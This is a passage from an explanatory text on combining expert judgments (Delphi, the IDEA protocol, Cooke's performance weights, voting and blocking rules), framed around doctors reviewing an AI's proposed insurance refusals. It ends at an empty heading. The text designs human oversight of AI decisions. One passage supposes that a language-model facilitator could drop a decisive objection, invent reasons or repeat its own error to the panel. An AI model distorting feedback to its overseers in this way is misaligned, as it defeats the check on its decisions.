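Delphi is a way of questioning a group of experts without bringing them together. It comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added its central element, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, in 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes Delphi's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group.

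The method works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers never reveal who gave which answer.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, usually by giving the median and the range that contains the middle half.
3. The experts see the summary and answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, the organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer.
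4. The organisers repeat the cycle. Helmer-Hirschberg used four questionnaires, but Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that answers converge mainly between the first and second rounds.
5. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the final answers, so the experts don't have to agree on it.

Each feature addresses a weakness of meetings. Dalkey (1969) notes in *The Delphi Method* that the person who talks most strongly influences a group, although talking a lot has little to do with knowledge. Anonymity reduces that influence. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that serves personal interests instead of the problem, and the final statistic reduces pressure to conform because it includes dissenting answers.

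### Delphi against meetings and single-round surveys

Dalkey tested the method at RAND in 1968, mostly on students. The questions had numerical answers that the students could estimate but did not know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, each of two five-person groups answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's consensus was closer on the other 7, a difference that chance could explain. In a second experiment, small groups discussed 20 questions after a round of anonymous feedback. The discussion made the overall median more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on eight.

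Dalkey also compared first-round and second-round answers to 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. Feedback therefore improved about 64% of the medians that changed, though most of the improvements were small.

RAND later published *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Gene Rowe and George Wright had more studies to review in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Members of a statistical group answer once and never see each other's answers. Delphi groups beat statistical groups in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

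These counts favour Delphi but do not show how large its advantage was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and note that laboratory versions differ from the original method in the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback. An insurer can conclude that collecting separate answers and then giving feedback usually works better than a meeting, but not that it needs Delphi in particular.

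### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose five doctors estimate how many of 1,000 patients will need a second knee operation. They answer 20, 40, 50, 90 and 120, and the true number is 100. After seeing the median of 50, each doctor moves halfway towards it, so the answers become 35, 45, 50, 70 and 85. The spread has halved, but the median is still 50. The range of answers no longer includes the true number, so anyone who reads the narrower spread as greater certainty is worse off than before.

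The median can improve only if somebody's answer crosses it. If the doctor who first said 40 learns of a new study and changes that answer to 80, while the others keep their original answers, the median rises to 80. Dalkey found that both kinds of movement occur. People did tend to move further when their first answer was further from the truth, but distance from the group's median had a much stronger effect. The spread of answers shrank more than the gain in accuracy justified.

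Feedback helped in Dalkey's experiments partly because people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it. When the others moved towards the group, the average shifted towards the more accurate members. This works only if the people who keep their answers are better informed. On a misleading insurance file, only one doctor may notice the crucial test result, and the summary of colleagues' answers then gives that doctor a reason to switch to the wrong answer.

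Many users of Delphi treat agreement as the goal. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that helps develop group consensus, "which is used as a form of evidence". For a consultation point, consensus reached after feedback is weak evidence. If a panel splits 3–2 and then votes 5–0 after seeing the split, the insurer should record both results and treat the case as close unless the doctors who switched can name a fact that changed their minds.

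Whether the feedback should include reasons is less clear. When Dalkey passed on the reasons for unusual answers, accuracy did not improve. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, cites later research suggesting that real improvement depends on sharing reasons. The kind of question may explain the difference. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa had few facts to offer each other, whereas a doctor who has spotted a contraindication on page 40 of a file can give colleagues a good reason to change their answer.

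### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's two private answers but lets the experts talk in between. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Experts investigate the question on their own and give a private first estimate.
2. They see the group's estimates without names, then discuss them with a facilitator. The purpose is to clear up different readings of the question and to test the evidence, not to reach agreement.
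3. Each expert gives a second private estimate, which nobody else needs to approve.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

To estimate a quantity, experts give four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. For a probability, they give only the first three. Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) report in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that the four-question version reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles, the method used in Cooke's classical model.

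*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a test in which 25 people, in five groups of five, forecast whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. Their average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Earlier surveys and prediction markets had classified between 58% and 86% correctly, but on different findings, so the results are only loosely comparable. After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The improved estimates moved by 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse by 11.

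In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues ran the whole protocol by teleconference and email. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate. Groups as a whole gained less. Six of the eight became more accurate, but only about half of the changes to groups' best estimates were improvements. Calibration improved more clearly, with the groups' 80% ranges containing the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

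Some of the largest corrections came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey of a reef, then corrected the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Another had confused the reef's location. Averaging the first answers would have included these mistakes without revealing them.

Neither test had a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so a second look alone may explain part of the improvement. Discussion can also make experts' errors more alike, although Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between forecasters was effectively the same before and after it. The insurer can limit any damage by returning to the private estimates that the experts gave before the discussion.

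### What the experts should see

The doctors need the original evidence, such as test results, letters and images, rather than the AI's summary of it. If the file is too long to read in full, the AI can mark passages, but the doctors must be able to open everything else. The AI that proposes the decision should not choose which pages to include, because the same mistake could then affect both its proposal and the check on it.

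The question should specify every condition that could change the answer. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends stating details such as the time, place, units and method of measurement. "Is this treatment appropriate?" leaves the doctor to guess whether cost matters and whether "appropriate" means better than nothing or better than the alternatives. The insurer could instead ask, "On the evidence in this file, and under the coverage guideline in force today, is a knee replacement medically necessary for this patient within the next three months?" It can test the wording by giving the same five files to several doctors and asking what they took the question to mean.

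The doctors also need to know the alternatives and what will follow from each answer. For the knee replacement, the alternatives might be approval, refusal, physiotherapy first or a request for a new scan. The doctors should be able to answer that the file is insufficient, because a forced yes or no would hide that nobody could judge the case properly. The file should also include the physician's recommendation. It may influence the reviewers, but California's law requires them to consider it, and it often contains clinical reasoning that appears nowhere else.

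Experts should see other information only after giving their first answer. The guide warns that they can anchor on background material, meaning their estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. It recommends supplying past data and trends only for the discussion. The insurer should likewise withhold colleagues' answers, the approval rate for similar requests and, above all, the AI's recommendation and confidence score until the expert has answered.

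### Before or after the AI's recommendation

In *EduPanel*, published in July 2026, Dong, Lin and Lee studied how experts respond to an AI's judgment after making their own. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. In a second round, the experts saw an AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed and could revise their own score. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that 26 of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

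The experts caught 44% of the planted errors. An error counted as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts gave the same low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still caught only 55% of those that were four points off, the maximum possible.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Of the revisions they made after a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score and away from the right one. Most of the AI's errors therefore did little damage to the experts' own ratings, even when the experts did not object.

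This is a strong reason to ask "Is this treatment necessary?" instead of "Do you object to this refusal?" Suppose 150 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong. If doctors objected to only 44% of those, 84 wrongful refusals would go out. If the doctor's own answer decided the case, no refusal would go out just because a doctor failed to object. The 44% rate may not carry over, because judging teaching videos is very different from judging medical files, but the two questions would still measure different things.

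Showing the experts the AI's answer afterwards helped somewhat. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, the reference scores partly reflected the AI's comments. The gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' blind ratings. The AI also found that a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct.

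Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's score first, so their experiment does not measure how much the order matters. To see how it could matter, suppose the insurer's AI is wrong on 15% of 1,000 requests, and one doctor reviews each. In this example, doctors who judge without seeing the AI's answer catch 80% of its errors but also disagree with 20% of its correct answers. Suppose also that doctors who see the AI's answer first agree with it more often, so they catch only 60% of its errors but wrongly overrule only 10% of its correct answers.

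If the insurer simply follows the doctor, blind review produces 200 wrong decisions, and review after seeing the AI's answer produces 145. Seeing the answer first looks better because this AI is more accurate than a single doctor. But if the insurer sends every disagreement to three more doctors who judge independently, the result reverses:

| | Doctor judges blind | Doctor sees the AI's answer first |
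|---|---|---|
| AI errors the doctor misses | 30 | 60 |
| Disagreements sent to three more doctors | 290 | 175 |
| Wrong decisions after their majority vote | 30 | 18 |
| Total wrong decisions | 60 | 78 |
| Extra fees (euros) | 87,000 | 52,500 |

Blind review prevents 18 more mistakes, worth 360,000 euros, for 34,500 euros in extra fees. Its advantage comes from the disagreements, which reveal more of the AI's errors. The insurer should have doctors answer before they see the AI's recommendation, record that answer so that nobody can alter it, and then show them the recommendation with its reasons. The doctors can give a second answer if they have found something new.

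A fixed gate can reveal the AI's recommendation. If only proposed refusals go to doctors, they will know that the AI recommended refusal in every case they see. Mixing in the randomly sampled approvals and the closed test files makes the recommendation harder to guess, but does not make the review fully blind. With 1,000 proposed refusals and 300 sampled approvals, a doctor who always assumes that the AI recommended refusal will still be right 77% of the time.

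### How long the decision can wait

The published methods are slow for individual cases. In Dalkey's comparison of meetings and questionnaires, questions took about half an hour each, in blocks of five. The replication study also took about half an hour per finding, split equally between private work and discussion. The reef study lasted five weeks. Hemming and colleagues' guide allows two to six weeks for up to 20 or 30 questions, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

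If five doctors spent half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed refusals a month, the insurer would need 2,500 hours of their time, roughly the work of 16 full-time doctors. Most of the discussion would be wasted, because most of the panel's errors come from close votes. If five independent doctors are each right 80% of the time, their first vote splits 3–2 in 25.6% of cases. The majority is wrong in a fifth of those cases, which accounts for 5.1 of the 5.8 percentage points in the panel's error rate.

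The insurer can therefore limit the second round to cases where the doctors split 3–2. If the round costs 50 euros per doctor, or 250 euros per case, it pays for itself by correcting a net one wrong majority in every 80 split cases. Discussion would have to correct only slightly more majorities than it spoils, which the results of both IDEA tests make plausible. It would not help when the doctors share an error and agree from the start.

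The best procedure depends on how long the decision can safely wait:

| Time available | Procedure | If too few experts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | One or three experts on call answer separately, once | Take the preset safe action and keep calling |
| Hours to a few days | Private answers first; an exchange of reasons and a second private answer if the panel is closely split | Call reserve experts well before the deadline, then take the preset action |
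| Weeks | A full IDEA or Delphi exercise, to write a rule for many cases | Keep the old rule and the fixed gate in place |

California's 72-hour limit for urgent requests allows time for two short rounds by phone or online, but not for several weeks of emails. A long procedure makes sense when the insurer writes its guideline for a new drug, since thousands of later decisions will depend on the answer. The system can then apply the guideline in seconds and consult a panel only about patients the guideline does not clearly cover.

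### When no answer arrives

Experts who agree to take part do not always finish. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 people who completed the first round, or 24%, withdrew before the second. If each of five doctors independently failed to answer 24% of the time, all five would answer in only a quarter of cases. With seven doctors, at least five would answer 78% of the time. Paid reviewers should be more reliable than volunteers, but the insurer still needs to set a minimum number of answers and keep a list of reserves. It should not automatically use the first five answers, because the fastest reviewers may be the least careful.

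If the first three members of a five-person panel agree, the system does not need to wait for the other two. If they disagree, it should contact a reserve expert before the deadline. For a 72-hour decision, the system might send the first reminder after 12 hours and pass the case to reserve experts after 24.

If the deadline still passes without enough answers, the system needs an action that the designer chose in advance. Carrying out the AI's own proposal would turn the gate into a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, exactly when the experts are overloaded. For many systems, doing nothing is the safe choice. An AI agent that proposes deleting a database, for example, can leave it untouched until someone replies.

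Doing nothing is unsafe for a patient who needs surgery this week, because a pending request has the same effect as a refusal. The insurer could instead approve the treatment, or only the part that cannot wait, such as the first days of a hospital stay. Approving by default is expensive when most proposed refusals are correct. If ten cases a month reach the deadline and the AI is right in 85% of them, approving all ten costs an average of 170,000 euros, while refusing them all costs 30,000.

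Denial by default is cheaper, however, but it harms patients whose files no doctor has judged, and California does not allow it. With approval by default, the insurer pays, and it also decides how many doctors to employ. It can avoid most of the 170,000 euros by paying reserve doctors, since a panel of five for each of the ten cases would cost only 5,000 euros. The record should list defaults separately from experts' decisions. Otherwise a month in which no one answered could look like one in which the doctors approved everything.

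### Language models as facilitators

RAND researchers expected computers to take over part of the organisers' work. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, predicted that each expert would have a console, and that a computer would calculate the group's response and send it back. Ordinary software can do this for numbers and votes. A language model could also handle written answers by removing names, grouping similar arguments and pointing out when two experts have read the question differently. This could shorten the gap between rounds from days to minutes.

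A facilitator also influences the result most through the feedback. A model that summarises five doctors' reasons might leave out the one objection that matters because only one doctor raised it. It might make a hesitant argument sound firm, or add a plausible reason that nobody gave. If the model that proposed the refusal also writes the summary, it can repeat its original mistake to the panel as if it were a colleague's opinion.

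EduPanel gives some idea of the risk, because its second round resembles a Delphi round in which the feedback comes from a language model instead of colleagues. The model's scores were too high by an average of 0.67 points on criteria that depended on the picture and 0.24 on those that depended only on the words. Every expert saw the same scores. After the second round, agreement between the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues treat this as evidence that the AI helped the experts judge more consistently. But experts who all move towards the same biased score would also agree more, so the rise alone does not show that their judgments improved.

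A small panel may not need summaries. In the replication study, participants' written reasons on the main question averaged 26 words. Five such answers come to about 130 words, which a doctor can read in under a minute. The insurer can remove names and other identifying details and pass the answers on otherwise unedited. Summaries become useful when dozens of experts take part, for example in writing a coverage guideline.

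In that case, ordinary software should calculate the medians and count the votes, and each point in the model's summary should link to the original comments. Each expert should check how the summary presents their reasons before the others see it. The insurer should use a different model from the one that proposed the decision, although two models can still share some errors. The insurer can also test the facilitator by planting a decisive minority argument in practice rounds and counting how often the summary includes it.

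## Combining the answers into a decision

When three doctors review an insurer's proposed refusal of treatment and one objects, the insurer still needs a rule for combining their answers. The refusal goes out under a majority rule, but the patient gets the treatment if any one doctor can block the refusal. The method also matters for numerical estimates, which can be averaged in several ways.

### Averaging estimates

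Suppose the insurer is writing a guideline for a knee operation and wants to know how many of 1,000 patients will need a second operation within a year. Three doctors each give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Each doctor already has two scores from answering seed questions, one for calibration and one for information. Narrower ranges earn a higher information score.

| Doctor | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Calibration | Information |
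|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 30 | 50 | 110 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Rheumatologist | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Radiologist | 240 | 250 | 260 | 0.002 | 2.0 |

The average of the three medians is 127, far above what the surgeon and the rheumatologist expect, because one extreme answer can move an average a long way. The middle of the three medians is 80, and it would still be 80 if the radiologist had said 900. That makes it a robust choice when nobody can test the experts. But the insurer can't tell from either number how uncertain the panel is.

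Averaging the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles gives a range from 103 to 163. None of their three medians falls in that range, so averaging produces a confident estimate that none of the experts would give.

Averaging the distributions avoids this. The insurer picks a number, such as 100, and averages the doctors' probabilities that the true figure is below it. If probability is spread evenly between neighbouring percentiles, the surgeon gives an 87.5% chance that the figure is below 100, the rheumatologist 72.5% and the radiologist 2%, for an average of 54%. Repeating this for other numbers gives a combined distribution with a median of 94 and a 90% range from 32 to 258, which is wide because the doctors disagree.

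Taylor and Meng consider this extra width a weakness of averaging distributions and describe averaging percentiles as a sharper and potentially better calibrated alternative. Data from real panels, however, favour averaging distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaged percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies, while distributions averaged with equal weights failed in only one.

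How the answers are combined also affects the best estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

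### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weighting gives the radiologist a third of the influence despite a calibration score of 0.002. Cooke's classical model instead makes each expert's weight proportional to

calibration × information, if calibration is at or above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

With a cut-off of 0.05, the surgeon gets 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, the rheumatologist gets 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24, and the radiologist gets nothing. Dividing by the total of 0.72 gives the surgeon two-thirds of the weight and the rheumatologist one-third. The combined chance of a figure below 100 is then 2/3 × 87.5% + 1/3 × 72.5% = 82.5%.

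| Method | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Average of percentiles | 127 | 103 to 163 |
| Average of distributions, equal weights | 94 | 32 to 258 |
| Average of distributions, performance weights | 63 | 30 to 120 |

Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that the theory behind the score requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts usually try each possible cut-off and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring set of weights gave one expert all the weight. Some analysts therefore set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some influence. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, calls this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well.

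A common variant recalculates the information score for each question. An expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question then has less influence on the combined answer to that question, but keeps their influence on the others.

### The evidence from 49 studies

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the weights on 49 studies carried out since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. In a working version, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), they counted 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed the calibration test at the 5% level. The published version has 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and again about three-quarters of the experts failed. Most panels had at least one or two members who passed.

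Researchers seldom learn the true answers to a study's real questions, so the team used cross-validation on the seed questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and used the other 20% to compare performance weighting with equal weighting. For a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights on eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the two.

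Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of less than one in five million. Performance weighting's score was typically 1.63 times the other method's.

Performance weighting's gain in the combined score came entirely from narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the test questions was worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Equal weighting can be well calibrated even when most of the experts are overconfident, because combining narrow ranges in different places produces a wide one. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid surprises therefore gains less from performance weighting than the combined score suggests.

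Performance weights also improved the best estimates, but most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions, which requires no seed questions. Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted distribution. Equal weighting therefore had errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13).

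### Whether the differences between experts are real

Critics, including Robert Winkler and colleagues, have suggested that noise may explain much of the difference between experts' scores. One expert may have been tired, or another may have been lucky with the questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the random expert hypothesis, by shuffling the answers within each panel:

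1. For each seed question, they dealt the panel's answers out at random to the same number of made-up experts.
2. They scored the made-up experts in the usual way.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the scores with those of the real panel.

Shuffling spreads a bad expert's misses over the whole panel, so a panel with some very good and some very bad members becomes uniformly mediocre. If the original differences between experts were only noise, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one, and its average calibration score should rank in the top 5% of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences may still be only noise in about a fifth of the panels.

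The result is strong evidence that differences between experts persist during a test. But weights can still do harm if a short test measures those differences badly, so the result does not quite support Cooke and colleagues' further claim that equal weighting is worse. People who combine economic forecasts have long found that a simple average often beats weights that should in theory be optimal, because the weights contain errors of their own. Cross-validation is the more relevant check because it includes those errors.

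### The critics' case and Cooke's reply

The weights do not always encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, an issue Clemen (2008) raised in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. Suppose an expert is sure that all ten of their 90% ranges will contain the true value, with five of the values above the expert's medians and five below. The calibration score would be 0.55. The expert could raise it to 0.68 by giving an absurd range on one question, because a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. Cooke replies that the method rewards honesty over a large set of questions, and that rewarding each answer separately is a different goal from producing a good combined distribution.

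Clemen also tested performance weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke replied that this procedure is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it. Cooke (2013) illustrates this in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one toss that landed tails gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads then rises to 68%, so it scores worse when tested on the removed toss.

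Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Two analyses by Lin and Cheng, which also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of them.

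Cooke or his co-authors carried out much of this validation, on studies that used his method. However, they have published the data, so critics can check the validation. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to a sceptical evaluation by Bolger and Rowe, objects that the evaluation did not use these data.

The critics' claim that the weights are unstable is better supported. In a study of how pollution spreads through the air, with 23 seed questions, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which single question was removed. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights on different sets of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot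 show that the weights in a particular study are reliable.

Short tests make such swings more likely. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on five seed questions, and a 14% chance on ten. The choice of questions also matters. In the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

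The remaining objection is the time and effort that weighting takes. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the weights to the eight groups from the Great Barrier Reef study. They struggled to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, and the analysis was slow. The weighted ranges were narrower than the equally weighted ones by about 10% of the spread of all the experts' answers, with little difference in calibration. Even this modest gain may be overstated, because the researchers scored the combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

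### When equal weights are the better choice

Equal weighting is the sensible default when an organisation has no good seed questions, or fewer than about ten. It is also safer when no expert on the panel scores well, as in a study of surgery for obstetric fistula where all eight experts scored poorly. When Cooke based the weights on only one or two seed questions, an expert who happened to do well on those could dominate the result, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 21 of 55 trials.

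Good results on the full set of seed questions are not enough to justify performance weights. In a San Diego study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting 0.36 on the questions used to set the performance weights. In cross-validation, performance weighting scored less than half as much as equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that such a result could be a reason to choose equal weights for that study.

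For its knee guideline, the insurer could start by asking for ranges and averaging the distributions with equal weights. Performance weights are worth using when thousands of later decisions depend on the answer, there are at least ten good seed questions, and cross-validation favours the weights. If the two methods lead to different guidelines, as they might with the three doctors above, the insurer has a good reason to seek more evidence before deciding.

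### Log-odds weights for yes-or-no judgments

Most of the insurer's reviews end in a yes or a no, and for these there is a simpler way to weight experts. Suppose a doctor is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true. The doctor then says "necessary" with probability *p* when the treatment is necessary and 1 − *p* when it is not. The answer is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the treatment really is necessary. When doctors err independently, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each doctor's vote should have the weight

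*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The insurer adds the weights of the doctors who say "necessary" and subtracts those of the doctors who say "unnecessary". A positive total favours approval if both answers were equally likely to be right before the doctors were consulted and wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly refusing.

A doctor who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Suppose the doctor at 90% says a treatment is necessary and two doctors at 70% disagree. Their combined weight is 1.69, which is less than 2.20, and the chance that the treatment is necessary is 62%. If three doctors at 70% disagree, their combined weight is 2.54, and the chance falls to 41%. A doctor who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because that doctor is wrong more often than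 right.

With these four doctors on a panel, the weighted vote is right in 91.0% of cases. Equal votes, with a coin toss to settle ties, are right in 84.7%, and the difference is worth 1,260 euros per case. But the best doctor alone is right in 90% of cases. Consulting the other three costs 300 euros and saves only 200 euros by preventing mistakes, so the insurer should not have asked them.

The weights can also reflect which mistakes a doctor tends to make. Suppose a doctor wrongly refuses 30% of necessary treatments but wrongly approves 10% of unnecessary ones. This doctor is 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely to say "necessary" when the treatment is necessary as when it isn't, which gives that answer a weight of 1.95. The doctor is 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely to say "unnecessary" when the treatment is unnecessary as when it is necessary, so that answer gets a weight of 1.10.

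Short tests can give the highest scorers far too much weight. A doctor who gets 25 out of 25 test files right would have an infinite weight and could outvote any number of colleagues. The correction from the chapter on testing, which adds 20 imaginary cases at the group's average accuracy of 80%, gives an estimate of 41/45 = 91% and a weight of 2.33. If the doctors' test scores are close together, equal votes are simpler and almost as accurate. If two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, their combined weight should be less than the sum of their separate weights.

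### How many objections should block an action

The insurer must also decide how many objections it takes to stop a refusal. The table compares three rules for a panel of three independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time. The last two columns assume the AI proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 150 are wrong.

| Rule | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Wrongful refusals sent out | Wrongful approvals |
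|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one objection blocks | 99.2% | 48.8% | 1 | 415 |
| A majority blocks | 89.6% | 10.4% | 16 | 88 |
| All three must object | 51.2% | 0.8% | 73 | 7 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the strictest condition for blocking is best. It leads to 80 mistakes, compared with 104 under the majority rule and 416 when a single objection is enough to block. The AI is right on 85% of its proposals, so it takes strong evidence to show that a particular one is wrong.

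The order changes if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. Before the review, the odds that a proposed refusal is wrong are 150 to 850, or 0.176. Each objection multiplies the odds by 4, and each vote for the refusal divides them by 4. The insurer should block the refusal when the resulting odds times the harm of a wrongful refusal exceed the harm of a wrongful approval.

With two objections and one vote in favour, the odds that the refusal is wrong are 0.176 × 4 = 0.71. Blocking it is then right if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful approval, or about 28,000 euros at the insurer's prices. With only one objection, the odds are 0.044 and the harm has to exceed about 453,000 euros. A majority rule therefore suits most refusals, but a single objection should be enough to block a refusal when the patient could die.

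The same calculation applies to other AI systems. An agent about to delete a company's only copy of its customer records should stop if even one expert objects, because waiting does little harm and the deletion could be ruinous. For changes that staff can reverse within minutes, even majority rule may be too cautious.

### The objection to unanimity

If one objection is enough to block an action, the panel has to be unanimous for it to go ahead. In a 1998 paper on jury verdicts, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used game theory to argue that a unanimity rule can make people vote against their own judgment.

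Suppose five doctors review proposed refusals, and a single objection blocks a refusal. Half of the proposed refusals are wrong, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each doctor's independent judgment is four times as likely to be right as wrong. If one doctor thinks a refusal is wrong, objecting changes the outcome only if none of the other four objects. But if all four have honestly judged the refusal to be right, the odds in its favour are 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1, even after counting the first doctor's doubts. A doctor who cares only about the right outcome should therefore keep quiet.

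If everyone reasons this way, a doctor's silence is no longer good evidence of what they think. At the balance point, where no doctor gains by changing strategy, doctors who think a refusal is wrong object only about 44% of the time. The panel then lets through 11.1% of bad actions and stops 37.2% of good ones. Unanimity does worse on both counts than an honest majority vote among the same five doctors, which would let through 5.8% of bad actions and stop 5.8% of good ones. Adding doctors makes unanimity less safe, and with twelve the panel lets through 13.9% of bad actions.

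The argument depends on doctors knowing the rule and thinking through what their vote would change. Many will say what they think, especially if they judge separately and the insurer scores them against closed files. But a milder version of the problem still seems likely wherever a single objection causes delay and annoyance, because each doctor can hope that a colleague will object instead. The insurer can reduce the temptation to stay silent by asking doctors whether the treatment is necessary, without mentioning a veto, and letting software apply the rule.

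Another option is to let a single objection pause an action without blocking it. If one doctor reports a test result that the AI missed, somebody can check the file in a few minutes, and the panel then votes again.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Three independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time will split in 48% of cases. A manager who could choose the voting rule after seeing the votes could choose the outcome in any of those cases. The manager could let a refusal stand by requiring all three doctors to object to it, or get an approval by requiring only one objection.

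People combining estimates could also pick the method that gives the result they want. Suppose the knee guideline allows automatic approval if there is at least an 80% chance that fewer than 100 patients in 1,000 will need a second operation. For the three doctors above, performance weighting gives 82.5% and equal weighting gives 54%, so the choice of method determines whether the guideline allows automatic approval. In studies that use Cooke's method, experts or decision-makers usually agree beforehand to use whichever combination scores best on the seed questions, as Hemming and colleagues describe. They don't know which combination that will be until the scores are in, but nobody can choose it to get the answer they want.

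The written rule should cover the weights and when they change, the number of answers needed, and how to count a doctor who says the file is insufficient. The software should apply the rule automatically and store the version used with each case. The insurer can change the rule when it learns something new, but the change should apply only to cases no expert has seen.

### Ties and dissent

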